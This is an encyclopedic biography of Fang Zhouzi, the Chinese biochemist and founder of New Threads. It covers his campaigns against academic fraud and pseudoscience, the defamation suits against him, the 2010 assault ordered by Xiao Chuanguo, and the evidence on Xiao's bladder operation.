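# Fang Zhouzi (Fang Shimin): biochemist, founder of New Threads and campaigner against scientific fraud

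## From biochemistry to New Threads, 1967 to 1999

Fang Shimin (born 28 September 1967) is a Chinese biochemist who left laboratory research to write about science. Under the pen name Fang Zhouzi, he became the private citizen best known for exposing academic fraud in China. He and his readers posted accusations of plagiarism, invented data and inflated career claims on his main outlet, the Chinese-language website New Threads (Xin Yu Si). In 2012 he shared the first John Maddox Prize, which the journal *Nature* and the British charity Sense about Science award for defending sound science despite difficulty or hostility. Critics have called him a vigilante and accused him of plagiarism, which he denies.

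Fang explains the pen name as a classical Chinese expression for two boats sailing side by side, one representing science and the other literature. It also plays on his surname, which is the first character of the expression. The last character, *zi*, is the old suffix of respect in names such as Kongzi (Confucius) and Laozi. Most Chinese readers will know *fangzhou* better as the word for Noah's ark, which is an odd association for Fang because he devoted a section of his website to criticism of Christianity.

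The fullest account of Fang's early career is his own serial memoir, published on Substack in 2026 under a title that means roughly "How I became an unemployed drifter". He wrote it almost thirty years after the events, when he had many enemies and a reputation to protect. Its outline of his degrees and jobs agrees with what others have written about him, but for private conversations, readership and several claims to have been first, there is mostly only his word.

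### Training as a biochemist

Fang comes from Yunxiao County in Fujian, on China's south-east coast. He graduated from the University of Science and Technology of China in 1990 and went to the United States the same year. He earned a doctorate in biochemistry at Michigan State University in 1995.

Fang's doctoral research was on transcription, the step in which a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA. Many of these RNA copies then serve as instructions for building proteins. An enzyme called RNA polymerase does the copying, but in organisms whose cells have a nucleus, from yeast to humans, it cannot find the start of a gene without help. Fang studied the general transcription factors, a group of proteins that first gather on the DNA near the starting point, then bring the polymerase into position and help it open the double strand. They are called "general" because the cell needs them for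 practically every gene that codes for a protein.

*我是怎么成为无业游民的（十一）* (Fang, 2026) describes two research directions open to Fang as he finished his doctorate. He could turn to specific transcription, which happens only in certain conditions, such as in a cancer cell or an HIV-infected cell, and often involves additional factors. Or he could stay with the general process and study it inside the cell. At Michigan State he had worked with cell-free experiments, in which the researcher extracts DNA, removes everything bound to it, and lets transcription run in a test tube. Such experiments are a good way to identify the components transcription needs, but a poor guide to what happens in a nucleus, where DNA is never bare.

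A human cell fits about two metres of DNA into a nucleus roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across by winding it around proteins called histones. Eight histone molecules form a thick round disc, which Fang compares to a Chinese chess piece. The DNA goes around the disc not quite twice, and the two together are called a nucleosome. Each chromosome has many thousands of nucleosomes. Before the cell can transcribe a gene, or copy it into RNA, it has to loosen the DNA from the histones, so whatever controls the loosening may also affect which genes the cell uses. Fang recalls that by the mid-1990s biologists had largely worked out the basic machinery of transcription, and the role of the histones had become the fashionable problem.

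New doctors of biology usually did postdoctoral research before running their own laboratories. Fang expected to do two postdoctoral stints, the first on the East Coast and the second in California, where he meant to stay. He disliked big cities, so he passed over New York and Boston and wrote to laboratories at Cornell, Pennsylvania State University and the University of Rochester. He gave a talk about his doctoral work at each and received offers from all three. Rochester was then richer than it is now, thanks to gifts from Kodak, the film company headquartered in the town, and people called the university a little Harvard. Fang says he chose it for the research problem.

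The Rochester laboratory studied histones in *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled freshwater organism. It suits this research because each cell has two nuclei, one with active genes and one that is almost inactive, so researchers can compare active and inactive DNA within the same cell. The group had published an unexpected finding in *Cell*, a leading biology journal. Fang says he would never have noticed the laboratory without that paper, and he went there to build on it.

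After several months of failing to reproduce the result, he telephoned his doctoral supervisor at Michigan State. The supervisor told him to leave quickly and find another laboratory working on transcription, a field where the supervisor knew people, and promised him the strongest letter of recommendation he could write. Fang took the advice. This is his own account, which names no one in the laboratory and alleges no misconduct. It is little evidence of whether the *Cell* paper was right, since a newcomer can fail for a few months because of a bad reagent, a different strain or inexperience.

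He did reach California, joining the Salk Institute, a biological research centre near San Diego, but resigned in September 1998. He then spent two months in China, his first visit in eight years. Fang (2026) recalls in *我是怎么买成为无业游民的（十四）* that the country had become a strange other world. This was a practical difficulty because he now intended to live as a writer and expected most of his readers to be on the mainland. For some years afterwards he returned for about a month each year, partly to keep up with its changes.

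### From a newsgroup to a website

He did not start from nothing as a writer. Through his years in American laboratories Fang had been writing for ACT, short for alt.chinese.text, an internet newsgroup in Chinese. A newsgroup was a public discussion board, older than the web, whose messages passed from one computer network to the next, so that a student in Michigan and a student in England could read and answer the same posts. ACT's public was Chinese students abroad. It could hardly have been anyone else, since by Fang's reckoning China had no internet until 1996, and even then the international connection was so narrow that users inside and outside the country mostly kept to themselves. (An online post of his from 1995 would come back to him much later as an accusation of plagiarism.)

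New Threads grew out of this milieu, first as a literary magazine and then as a website. Fang founded it, though some accounts call him a co-founder. It rose as the newsgroups declined. In *我是怎么成为无业游民的（十五）* (Fang, 2026), he describes how users left the boards for websites and how New Threads attracted many of the students. He calls it the earliest Chinese-language site and, for a time, the one with the most material. Since he is describing his own site, "earliest" is best read as "among the earliest".

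The New Threads website was running by 1998, and the magazine is older, although 2001 is sometimes given as the site's founding year. In his memoir, Fang writes that the site was busiest between 1998 and July 1999, when readers on the mainland sent it articles and advertising at one point brought in enough to pay its contributors. He wrote this long afterwards and has an interest in the matter, but an independent report also suggests that the site existed before 2001. The journalists Jia Hepeng and Hao Xin covered Fang's court cases for the American journal *Science*. In the Chinese version of their article, *中国打假人士遭遇诽谤判决打击;支持者团结起来* (贾 and 郝, 2006), they write that he first attacked fraud in 2001, after reading false advertising for "nucleic acid" food supplements, and only then began to use his website to refute pseudoscience and expose misconduct. So 2001 is the year the site changed its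 purpose.

Fang calls the period from 1998 to mid-1999 the time when the Chinese internet and the outside world were most open to each other. The international connection had widened, and China had not yet built the national firewall, which blocks foreign websites for users inside the country. The first people on the mainland to use the web were university teachers, students, writers, editors and journalists, and many of them read New Threads. This audience was unusually useful to Fang, a writer without an employer, because some readers sent him manuscripts and others could commission work from him.

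Fang says the firewall began in July 1999 because of the Falun Gong affair. It never completely blocked New Threads. 贾 and 郝 reported that in 2006 the Chinese government was blocking the US-based site but not its mirrors.

### Falun Gong and the petition of 1999

Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that formed around the teacher Li Hongzhi in China in the 1990s. It combines moral and religious teaching with *qigong*, breathing and movement exercises for which some masters claimed healing or supernatural powers. Fang came across it in 1996, when Li travelled to the United States to seek followers and a disciple posted Li's book *Zhuan Falun* on ACT. Fang thought it absurd that anyone believed it and wrote a point-by-point refutation. He says this may make him the first person to have criticised Falun Gong systematically. His claim covers only systematic criticism of Falun Gong itself, as scientists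 in China had been attacking the wider qigong movement for years.

One of these scientists was He Zuoxiu, a nuclear physicist who had worked on China's hydrogen bomb and belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 1994 he had led a group of scientists in opposing a liquid that its promoter said turned water into fuel. In 1999 a small popular-science magazine for young people, run by a teachers' college in Tianjin, published his short article against teenagers practising qigong. The article mentioned a graduate student at his institute who, he wrote, had developed mental problems through Falun Gong. By Fang's account, several thousand followers surrounded the college on 21 April to demand an apology. The college refused, and on 25 April followers gathered instead around Zhongnanhai, the compound in central Beijing where China's leaders work, which made news around the world.

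A Los Angeles reporter for the Voice of America, the American government's international broadcaster, then phoned Fang. The station's Chinese service, which had interviewed him before, had a large audience on the mainland, where the authorities no longer classed it as an enemy station. The reporter knew that Fang often wrote against religion and asked whether he knew anything about Falun Gong. They arranged a telephone debate for 21 May between Fang and the head of the movement's Southern California branch, a doctoral student in physics. The student did not appear. Fang says the student got scared and made an excuse. The debate became a twenty-minute interview with Fang alone.

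Fang had more to say than he could fit into twenty minutes, so he wrote a long essay whose title translates as "Falun Gong Dissected". He added others as events went on, more than ten in all. The science writer Guo Zhengyi later collected them in a booklet and published it in China without telling him. It was Fang's first book on the mainland.

In the spring of 1999, though, hardly anyone there could print such criticism. Official policy on qigong and "extraordinary powers" dated from Hu Yaobang, the Communist Party's general secretary for much of the 1980s, and barred the press from promoting, criticising or debating them. In practice, Fang writes, nobody interfered with promotion, but critics got into trouble. People at the Academy of Sciences told Fang that He Zuoxiu was under heavy pressure and that some in the leadership blamed He for stirring up the whole affair. Fang therefore posted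 an open letter online in He's support and invited signatures. By Fang's own count it drew more than 1,400, and he thinks it may have been the first petition on the Chinese internet. Meanwhile, mainland authors who wanted to attack Falun Gong but had nowhere to publish sent their articles to New Threads.

The petition defended a scientist's freedom to criticise a popular movement at a time when officials preferred silence. He Zuoxiu was not himself a strong advocate of free inquiry. He was a party member and a convinced Marxist who had argued that Marxist philosophy should guide the natural sciences, and he wanted the state to play a stronger role in them. In July 1999 the government banned Falun Gong nationwide, with He's support, and the view that Fang had published from abroad against official policy became official policy. If Fang is right about the firewall, the crackdown also closed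 the open connection through which mainland readers had found him.

### First columns on the mainland

By then he was already being published in print. He got his first column on the mainland through an old acquaintance from ACT, a former student in Britain who wrote there as Laomao ("Old Cat"). Laomao had gone home to edit *Computer Weekly*, a supplement of the national newspaper *China Youth Daily* that was later renamed *Digital Youth*. He asked Fang for a weekly piece about the Chinese-language internet overseas, which few of the paper's readers had seen. When Fang ran out of material, he turned to reviewing websites and commenting on online life in general. The column lasted about two years, until Laomao left.

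The second was closer to the work that made his name as a science writer. On his visit in 1998, Fang had spent a lot of time in bookshops, where he found books against evolution and imported books about the Bermuda Triangle and crop circles sold as popular science. He wanted an occasion to answer them, and found one in August 1999, when *China Youth Daily* published an article by one of its editors, Li Fang, under a headline announcing a coming earthquake in the study of history. Li argued that an advanced civilisation had existed before recorded history, citing alien visits to Earth, crystal skulls and mysterious numbers in the pyramids as evidence. Fang wrote a long reply that addressed this evidence point by point.

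The executive editor of *Science World* read the reply and contacted Fang. Most of the magazine consisted of translations from its partner, the Japanese popular-science monthly *Newton*, but the editors wanted material of their own. They offered Fang a regular column debunking such mysteries, the magazine's first column, and he began it later that year.

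## Exposing academic fraud and writing popular science, 2000 to 2009

Fang began posting accusations of misconduct on New Threads in 2000. He became known the next year through a case involving companies that sold health foods containing nucleic acid, the chemical family of DNA and RNA. Sellers claimed that this "gene food" could cure diseases by repairing damaged human genes, according to China Education and Research Network's *China Not Ready for Transgenosis Food* (2001). They also recommended it to people who were tired, pregnant or old. Fang told White (2012), in the *New Scientist* interview *risking life and libel suits to expose*, that more than a dozen Chinese biochemists took part in the scheme.

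The claim about repairing genes is wrong because digestion destroys the information in eaten DNA. That information lies in the order of the nucleotides, the units along a strand of DNA. Enzymes from the pancreas cut eaten DNA and RNA into short pieces and single nucleotides, and enzymes in the gut wall break most of these down further before the body absorbs them. The same few kinds of small molecule enter the blood whether the DNA came from a salmon or a cabbage, with no sequence left for a cell to use. Healthy adults do not run short of these molecules either, because their cells make nucleotides and recycle old ones, and nearly every food that was once a plant or an animal supplies more. Zhang Meng, a member of the group leading China's part in the Human Genome Project, made this last point publicly in 2001, so Fang was not the only scientist attacking the products.

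A weaker claim, that nucleotides are a useful nutrient for some people, is not absurd. A Japanese government fact sheet, NIBIOHN's *核酸 (DNA、RNA)*, notes that the body needs more nucleic acid when tissue is growing, as in a wound, and cites trials in which preterm infants given nucleotides had higher levels of two classes of antibody. Its reviewers found no human studies for the heart, digestion, diabetes or the nervous system.

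The Chinese government eventually issued warnings about the supplements, according to the judges' citation in *Fang Zhouzi Awarded the Inaugural John Maddox Prize* (2012), but it did not ban the whole category. In May 2005 it released trial rules for approving nucleic acid products along with a regulation on probiotic health foods, according to ChemLinked's *Provisions on the Application and Review of Probiotic Health Foods (Trial)*. Makers may apply only for the claim that such a product enhances immunity, according to RegASK's *China*. That claim is close to the one effect with some human evidence, although the evidence comes from premature babies, not adults.

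### How New Threads handled an accusation

Accusations usually began with an e-mail to Fang. Jia and Hao (2006) report in *China's Fraud Buster Hit by Libel Judgments; Defenders Rally Round* that he uncovered some cases himself but that most came from other people. Many informants worked in the laboratories involved and feared for their jobs. Mooney (2010) reports in *The lie detector* that by January 2010 Fang was getting more than twenty such e-mails a day and spending about four hours a day on them.

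In 2006 Fang told the *Nature* reporter David Cyranoski that he accepted about 10% of the letters he received, and only from people who identified themselves to him. He also asked for concrete evidence, did some checking of his own and sometimes consulted specialists. *China's Phony Science*, in The New Atlantis, reports him as saying that he would not print an informant's name without permission. The accusers whom critics called anonymous were therefore unknown to readers but, by his own rule, known to Fang. This gave some protection against hoaxes but did little for the accused, who could not tell whether a rival had written the charge.

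Publication lists were the easiest things to check. In November 2005 Fang went through the online CV of Liu Dengyi, a vice-president of Anhui Normal University, who listed a 2001 paper in the *American Journal of Botany* and three in *Ecology*. The botany paper had appeared in 1997, and Liu was not among its authors. None of the other three had appeared in *Ecology*, though a different journal, the *Journal of Ecology*, had published one of them in 1993, also without Liu as an author. When Jia, reporting for the science news site SciDev.Net, telephoned Liu's office for comment, the man who answered asked what the call was about and then said Liu was not there. The four papers disappeared from the CV, and the university took no disciplinary action.

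Once Fang was satisfied, he posted the accusation, and mainland newspapers often reported it. When he described his process to reporters, he did not mention asking the accused for an explanation first. The accused responded afterwards, in the press or to their employers, if at all. Fang told The New Atlantis that he had published a correction and an apology on the few occasions when a charge had proved groundless.

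After that it was up to the university, which alone could discipline its staff but also had its own reputation to protect. Most universities waited for the fuss to pass instead of opening an inquiry or reprimanding or dismissing the person. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research, had a misconduct committee that recorded 542 allegations between 1998 and early 2006. It settled most of them without publicity and first put names on its website in September 2005, when it barred three scientists from the foundation's grants for three years. Fang thought this too mild and too secretive to deter anyone.

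All the totals for New Threads come from Fang, and they do not always count the same thing. Early in 2006 he spoke of 300 cases of pseudoscience, plagiarism and other deceptions since 2000. By May he claimed nearly 500 cases of misconduct in four years, and in December Jia and Hao gave his tally as allegations against more than 500 people. The figure had passed 900 by January 2010, and the *New York Times* used it later that year. Fang said in August 2010 that he had averaged about 100 cases a year for ten years. That average roughly fits the later totals, but not a rise from 300 to nearly 500 within a few months of 2006.

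Few of these accusations led to an official inquiry, and even fewer led to a penalty. In Mooney's 2010 article, Fang counted 20 punishments among the 900 cases, about 2%, and said that most of those punished were students. He also said that the site had exposed about 20 members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and that nobody had officially investigated any of them. Fang attributed the low rate of punishment to universities shielding the guilty, but weak accusations could also explain it. Without inquiries, nobody can know how many of the 900 accusations were right. Fang Xuanchang, a science journalist and ally (no relation), argued that punishments were the wrong measure because the site's main effect was to frighten people who might otherwise have cheated. He may be right, though such deterrence is very hard to measure.

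### Liu Hui and Yang Jie

The best-documented success is the case of Liu Hui, assistant dean of the medical school at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Mooney (2006), in *Plagued by Plagiarism*, describes how a tip led Fang to Liu's online CV. Liu was a surgeon, but the CV listed a paper on the molecular biology of HIV. Fang looked it up and found that its author was a Chinese scientist in the United States with the same surname and first initial. He posted this in November 2005, along with doubts about Liu's work experience. Mooney calls the tip anonymous, which is hard to reconcile with Fang's rule unless Mooney means that the public never learned the name. The source's identity hardly matters in this case, because anyone could repeat the check.

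Liu said that the Tsinghua library, which had compiled the list, had misprinted it. The university reprimanded him that month and dismissed him in March 2006. Mooney gives two grounds: Liu had taken credit for a paper he had not written, and he had lied about working at New York University Medical Center. A library error might explain the first but not the second. Fang said that sources inside Tsinghua had told him the administrators acted reluctantly and only under pressure from Liu's colleagues.

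The following month, Tongji University in Shanghai removed Yang Jie as dean of its School of Life Science and Technology because, according to Mooney, he had falsified details on his résumé. Jia and Hao count this as a dismissal, as do other reports, but Mooney says more precisely that Yang stayed on as a professor. South China Morning Post's *Higher Calling* (2007) credits Fang with a third dismissal that year, that of Yang Jing'an, a professor in Hefei, for plagiarism.

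Fang regarded Liu's dismissal as an exception even at Tsinghua. He said that an associate professor of biology there had listed seven nonexistent papers, and that the university had later promoted this person to full professor.

### The open letter and the exchange in *Nature*

Laboratory results are much harder for outsiders to check than a CV, and an accusation about such results set off the argument over Fang's methods. On 26 March 2006 Si Lusheng, an immunopathologist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, used New Threads to attack a paper that Wei Yuquan, vice-president of Sichuan University, had published in *Nature Medicine* in 2000. Wei had reported that foreign endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, worked in mice as a vaccine against tumour growth. Si suspected that the data were invented. He thought the mice should have reacted to all the foreign proteins, not just a few, and he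 estimated that the experiments would have required 40,000 animals, a number he found unbelievable.

Wei denied any misconduct, and his university cleared him. Lieping Chen, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, also disagreed with Si, because immune systems often concentrate on one or a few foreign proteins, a well-known effect called immunodominance, and Wei had used fewer than 5,000 mice. Scientifically, Si's case looked much weaker than Fang's case against Liu Hui. But Wei did not make clear whether he would release his raw data, and the university disclosed so little about its inquiry that the neurobiologist Mu-ming Poo called it "a total joke".

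The case prompted Xin-Yuan Fu (Fu Xinyuan), an immunologist at Indiana University, to write an open letter to China's science minister, the head of the Academy of Sciences and other officials. He sent it on 8 May with 120 signatures, almost all from Chinese scientists working in the United States. They wrote that China had "neither consistent punishment for the guilty nor legitimate protection of the innocent". They wanted each institution to set up a committee to investigate allegations, with an outside committee to handle disputes it could not resolve. They also wanted the law to protect both accuser and accused, and both identities to stay confidential during the investigation. They objected to anonymous personal attacks in public before a proper inquiry. The letter did not name Fang, but readers took it as criticism of him.

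Cyranoski's report, *Named and shamed*, appeared in *Nature* on 25 May and brought the dispute to an international audience. Fu and Chen compared online accusations to *dazibao*, the handwritten wall posters that people used during the Cultural Revolution to denounce supposed enemies of the state. Chen recalled that anyone could write anything on a poster and readers assumed it was true. Several scientists told *Nature* they worried about the site's power but did not want to be named, for fear of becoming Fang's enemies. A week later the journal's editors called it "deeply problematic" that a website run by one man played such a large part in policing Chinese science. They recommended independent investigation offices like those in the United States, with protection for whistleblowers and a fair chance for the accused to show their innocence.

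Fang replied in the issue of 22 June. He called the comparison ridiculous because a dictator had controlled the Cultural Revolution, people had no freedom and the government itself persecuted them, whereas New Threads was free speech on the internet. He found it ironic that "self-appointed human-rights advocates" were asking the Chinese government to suppress media and public opinion. He agreed that China needed an official channel for allegations, which he said he had proposed in a 2001 speech in San Diego, but he thought it would not work properly without a free press. Zheng Huang of the University of Colorado, whose parents had suffered under the Red Guards, supported him in the same issue, pointing out that New Threads had no official power over anyone.

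Fang and Huang are right that a website is different from a state campaign of violence, but that does not answer Chen's narrower worry that readers believe accusations nobody has tested. Fang also overstated the letter's proposals, which were about inquiries and due process. He had some reason for alarm, though, because in a country without an independent press, a confidential inquiry can easily become no inquiry at all, as the Wei case had just suggested. Guosheng Wu, a Chinese scientist in Pennsylvania, made a more practical complaint in July. Articles on New Threads had called Hualiang Jiang, a drug researcher in Shanghai, an "idiot", and Wu suspected that a failed applicant for a job at Jiang's institute had written some of them. Wu wanted the site to publish only verified facts.

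China's science ministry at first said it knew nothing of the open letter. In July it promised to name scientists found guilty of fraud, and then set up an office for research integrity. At the end of 2006, Fang said he would, where appropriate, report cases to the new office and wait for a response before posting them, which was partly what his critics wanted. By early 2010 he had not heard of the office investigating any cases.

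### The defamation rulings of 2006

Three courts ruled against Fang in the second half of 2006. Private plaintiffs had sued him for damage to reputation, and the courts ordered apologies and compensation. Because these were civil cases, accounts that describe him as "convicted" of libel are misleading.

The first ruling came in July from a court in Wuhan, where the urologist Xiao Chuanguo had sued Fang over a 2005 essay. Fang had accused him of inflating his record by counting conference abstracts as papers in international journals, and questioned his claims about an operation Xiao had devised. Xiao called the accusations groundless. The judge found that Fang's criticisms "seriously lacked facts" and ordered him to apologise and pay $3,750. Fang appealed and lost. He ignored the ruling, and in 2009 the court deducted 40,763 yuan from a bank account.

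On 21 November an intermediate court in Beijing ruled for the widow and son of Liu Zihua, a provincial official who had died 14 years earlier. In a dissertation written in France in the 1930s, Liu had used the eight trigrams of the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese divination text, to predict a tenth major planet. After astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, now classed as a dwarf planet, in 2005, a Sichuan newspaper celebrated Liu for predicting it. Fang called the prediction pseudoscience and noted that a Chinese astronomer had already refuted it in the 1940s. The court objected that his words were "insulting" to Liu and ordered an apology and payment of 20,000 yuan, about $2,500, plus legal fees.

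The next day a court in Xi'an ruled for Xi'an Fanyi University, a private college that trains translators, and its president, Ding Zuyi. Chinese newspapers had cited a *Los Angeles Times* "report" that praised Ding and ranked his college tenth in China. In *Beijing Sci-Tech Report*, Fang quoted an education ministry spokesperson who said investigations had shown that the "report" was an advertisement paid for by the college. The court ordered Fang and the newspaper to pay the college $18,750 and Ding $1,250, plus legal fees. Going by Jia and Hao's account, this is the most troubling of the three judgments, because Fang was quoting a government official.

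Fang blamed corrupt courts, and his supporters blamed local favouritism. The supporters' explanation is plausible for Wuhan and Xi'an, where the plaintiffs were local institutions or their staff, but less so for Beijing. Courts did not always rule against him. By January 2010 he had faced eleven suits, of which he had lost three, five had been dismissed and three were pending. After the Wuhan ruling, a former classmate, Zhang Feng, and eight other Chinese expatriates in the United States founded a charity to help pay his costs, and it raised more than $10,000 within weeks. The science writer Guo Zhengyi and others started a second fund in China.

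### Popular science, Chinese medicine and modified crops

Fang told Mooney in 2010 that New Threads earned him nothing and that he lived on his popular-science books. *The Search for the Logic of Life* (2005) is about how the main ideas of biology, including evolution, developed. *Panic and Truth in the Age of Genes* (2005) deals with public fears about genetics, and *Science Makes Health* (2007) with medical and dietary claims. He also wrote shorter pieces on the history of science. In February 2009, around the bicentenary of Darwin's birth, New Threads published his essay on the turning point in Darwin's life. Fang begins it by saying that one chance event can shape a person's choices, then recalls his own first year of senior high school.

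*Criticising Chinese Medicine* (2007) made Fang more enemies than any of his other books. Traditional Chinese medicine explains illness through ideas such as *qi*, a vital energy, and the balance of yin and yang. Fang's position is *fei yi yan yao*, "abandon the medicine, test the drugs". He considers the theory obsolete, but thinks centuries of trial and error may have turned up some useful herbs. He wants researchers to test each herb for safety and effectiveness. Any that passes would become part of modern medicine, and he sees no need to call it Chinese.

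In a 2010 interview, Fang explained why experience alone is a poor guide to whether a remedy works. People in Guangdong drink herbal "cooling tea" for *shanghuo*, or "rising heat", a folk diagnosis that covers complaints such as mouth ulcers. Fang said some of these complaints come from viruses that stay in the body for life and flare up when immunity is low. The immune system suppresses the virus again after a while, with or without tea, but someone who has been drinking the tea will credit it for the recovery. He added that a common ingredient, *xiakucao* (self-heal), could suppress immunity and harm the liver.

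Tian Song, a philosopher of science at Beijing Normal University, told Jia that Fang and his allies went to extremes by labelling as pseudoscience everything that modern analytical science had not proven, including the classical theories of Chinese medicine. He thought they ranked science above other kinds of knowledge, such as ethics and philosophy, that deserved equal standing. He Zuoxiu, the physicist whom Fang had defended in 1999, replied that they left other kinds of knowledge alone and that only people who claimed to be doing science had to meet its standards. That reply applies to practitioners who say the theory is scientific. It is less clear how it applies to those who make no such claim, though a trial can still test a promise that a herb will cure a patient.

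Song Zhenghai, a historian of science at the Academy of Sciences, asked how a biologist could identify pseudoscience in other fields. Fang admitted that his expertise outside biology was limited but said that basic science and logic, much of it at high-school level, had been enough. Song also alleged that criticism from Fang and his allies, whom the press called the "science police", had led Shandong University to stop the courses and funding of Zhang Yingqing, who had proposed a theory called "holographic biology", and that the resulting stress and poverty had brought on Zhang's death in 2004. After the Liu Zihua ruling, Song organised a petition to remove the word "pseudoscience" from China's law on popularising science. It gathered 150 signatures and failed, according to Geall (2010), who wrote about Fang and his allies for *New Humanist*.

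Testing the drugs also requires trustworthy trials. Geall cites a 1998 systematic review in which every acupuncture trial from China had a positive result. Even an excellent treatment would fail some trials by chance, so a perfect record suggests that negative results went unpublished or that the trials were flawed.

Fang defended genetically modified food in articles and lectures when China had little of it. In 2001 the agriculture ministry had approved only pest-resistant cotton for commercial growing, and no food crops. The gut digests DNA, including inserted genes, which answers both the supplement sellers' promise and the common fear that eating modified food changes a person's genes. Some objections were stranger. Geall once attended an invited lecture at a leading Beijing university in which a professor linked genetic modification to crop circles.

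Greenpeace, which campaigned against modified rice in China, argued that nobody had shown such food to be safe in the long term. Fang dismissed the group as anti-scientific and only pretending to be environmentalist. But Zhu Zhen, deputy head of the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Genetics, also urged caution. He considered modified food neither harmful nor beneficial in itself, but in 2001 he called for tight supervision because of possible risks that would be hard to detect in the short term. The point about digestion does not address that concern, because the new protein that an inserted gene produces still needs testing for toxicity and allergy in each crop.

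## Assault, celebrity disputes and accusations against Fang, 2010 to 2014

Fang's most bitter dispute was with Xiao Chuanguo, the Wuhan urologist who had won a libel judgment against him in 2006. In 2010 Xiao paid to have Fang and another critic attacked. The dispute also raised the question of whether Xiao's operation for bladder control works, and surgeons in other countries continued testing it for years.

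### The quarrel with Xiao Chuanguo

By one account, Fang's dispute with Xiao began in 2001, when someone writing online as "Professor Muddle" (Hun Jiaoshou) complained to the journal *Science* that Fang had plagiarised one of its papers. Li Xiuqing (2011), in *方舟子涉嫌抄袭调查*, an investigation for the newspaper *Legal Weekly*, identifies the writer as Xiao and says that Fang discovered this only in 2005, when Xiao's personal details leaked. Li's account calls for caution because some of the material came from a persistent critic of Fang who writes as Yi Ming. If it is right, Fang had a personal reason to examine Xiao's CV closely.

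That same year Xiao became a candidate for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's elite scientific body. Fang objected that September in the *Beijing Sci-Tech Report* essay that led to the 2006 judgment. He wrote that members had to work full-time in China, but Xiao also worked at New York University Medical Center, as Jia reported. Fang added that Xiao was an assistant professor in New York, not an associate professor as his CV stated, and that only four of his 26 English-language publications were journal articles rather than conference abstracts. Xiao sued at once, and the academy's members voted against him before the court ruled. Xiao blamed the essay, but whether it influenced them is unknown. By September 2010 he had sued Fang five times, winning one case and losing two, with two undecided.

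By then Fang was also attacking the success rate that Xiao claimed for his operation. So was Fang's ally, the science journalist Fang Xuanchang, who was now an editor at the magazine *Caijing*.

### The attacks and the trial

On 24 June 2010 two men beat Fang Xuanchang with metal pipes and left a deep gash in his head. On 29 August assailants disabled Fang Zhouzi with pepper spray near his Beijing home and attacked him with a hammer. He escaped with slight injuries and believed they had meant to kill him.

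Xiao at first suggested that Fang had made up the assault. According to iMediaEthics' *Debunking Bad Journalism in China Can Be Dangerous*, he told the *Global Times* in September that he had "collected plenty of evidence to quash his lie". Eight days after that report, police arrested him at Shanghai's Pudong airport on his way back from training doctors in Argentina. *Patients protest Chinese doctor's risky surgery* (Wong, 2010) describes a videotaped interrogation in which Xiao said he had paid a distant relative 100,000 yuan, about $15,000, to hire two men. He said he wanted them to give his critics black eyes and swollen faces, but no permanent damage.

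The trial took half a day, on Sunday 10 October, under a simplified procedure. Prosecutors had chosen the charge of *xunxin zishi* ("creating a disturbance"), a broad public-order offence. The pro-Fang blog post *Xiao Chuanguo Sentenced to Five and Half Month Detention* (2010) reports that Xiao did not contest the charge but said he did not quite understand the term. The court sentenced Xiao and the relative, Dai Jianxiang, to five and a half months each. The three hired men got between 45 days and four months, according to SHINE's *Fraud busters' attackers go to prison*.

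The two victims called Xiao's sentence too lenient and said he had clearly intended to have them killed. Xiao's lawyer, Gao Zicheng, argued in SHINE's *Xiao 'Should Have Been Acquitted'* that this was only an attempted assault, that Fang Zhouzi had escaped without injury, and that a police penalty would have been enough. He also said that public opinion and the media had influenced the court. Gao's account omits Fang Xuanchang's head wound, and Xinhua's *Attackers of China's anti-fraud activist sentenced* (2010) reports that the court found slight injuries to Fang Zhouzi too. An intermediate court in Beijing upheld the sentence on 8 November (Jia and He, 2010, *Academic controversy leads to bloodshed*). Xiao left prison on 17 March 2011, still insisting that he was not guilty.

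After Xiao Chuanguo was arrested for hiring men to assault Fang, more than 30 urologists from the United States, Canada, France, India and elsewhere signed a letter supporting him. Several of them thought the operation he had invented was a good one.

### Does the Xiao procedure work?

The bladder empties when nerves from the sacral part of the spinal cord, near its lower end, make the bladder muscle contract. In spina bifida the spine does not close properly before birth, and these nerves often fail. An injury higher up the cord can also block signals between the brain and the bladder. Many patients have to drain their bladders through a catheter several times a day.

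Xiao's idea was to reroute part of a working leg nerve to the bladder. *Neurostimulation for Neurogenic Bowel Dysfunction* describes the technique. The surgeon opens the lower spine, cuts motor fibres of the fifth lumbar nerve (L5), which serves leg muscles, and joins them to the second or third sacral nerve root, which leads to the bladder. The leg loses part of its nerve supply, but the sensory fibres of L5 stay intact. Over the following months the cut motor fibres should grow down the sacral route. If they do, the patient can urinate by scratching the skin that L5 serves, because this sends a signal into the spinal cord that triggers a second signal to the bladder instead of the leg.

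The famous 85% success rate matches the result of a study Xiao led of 20 children with spina bifida. In *An artificial somatic-autonomic reflex pathway procedure for bladder control in children* (2005), Xiao, Du and colleagues reported that 17 of them gained satisfactory bladder control within a year. The study had no control group. A private hospital in Zhengzhou then advertised the operation with a *cure* rate of 80% to 85% among more than 400 patients, according to a lawsuit quoted by Xing and Xue (2010) in the *Zhengzhou Evening News*. The plaintiff had paid about 30,000 yuan for the operation on their six-year-old son. Three years later the boy still needed nappies, and his left leg had become weaker and thinner.

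Peng Jian, a lawyer for such patients, told Wong that he had documented 150 cases in which the operation had not helped or had made things worse. Peng was also Fang's lawyer, and patients with bad results had more reason to contact him, so his cases cannot show how often the operation failed.

Fang even said that the operation had a success rate of zero. In February 2012 a Shenzhen television station broadcast a series called *Fang Zhouzi Revealed*, in which patients said the surgery had worked for them, and the programme concluded that his claim was false. Fang had refused to be interviewed and called the station "shameless". He posted the name, photograph and CV of its director and called on the authorities to investigate. The station abruptly dropped the series after five days. Another satisfied patient, a 19-year-old student who came to support Xiao at his trial, told Wong that he had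 constantly wet himself until he had the operation at 13.

One real success is enough to disprove "zero", but it is harder to tell whether rerouting the nerve caused it. In spina bifida, the spinal cord often sticks to the surrounding tissue and stretches as the child grows. Freeing the cord, called detethering, can improve bladder function by itself, and a surgeon who opens the spine to reroute a nerve may also free the cord. A 2012 review, *Neurogenic Bladder*, also raises the possibility that cutting the sacral root alone accounts for some of the improvement.

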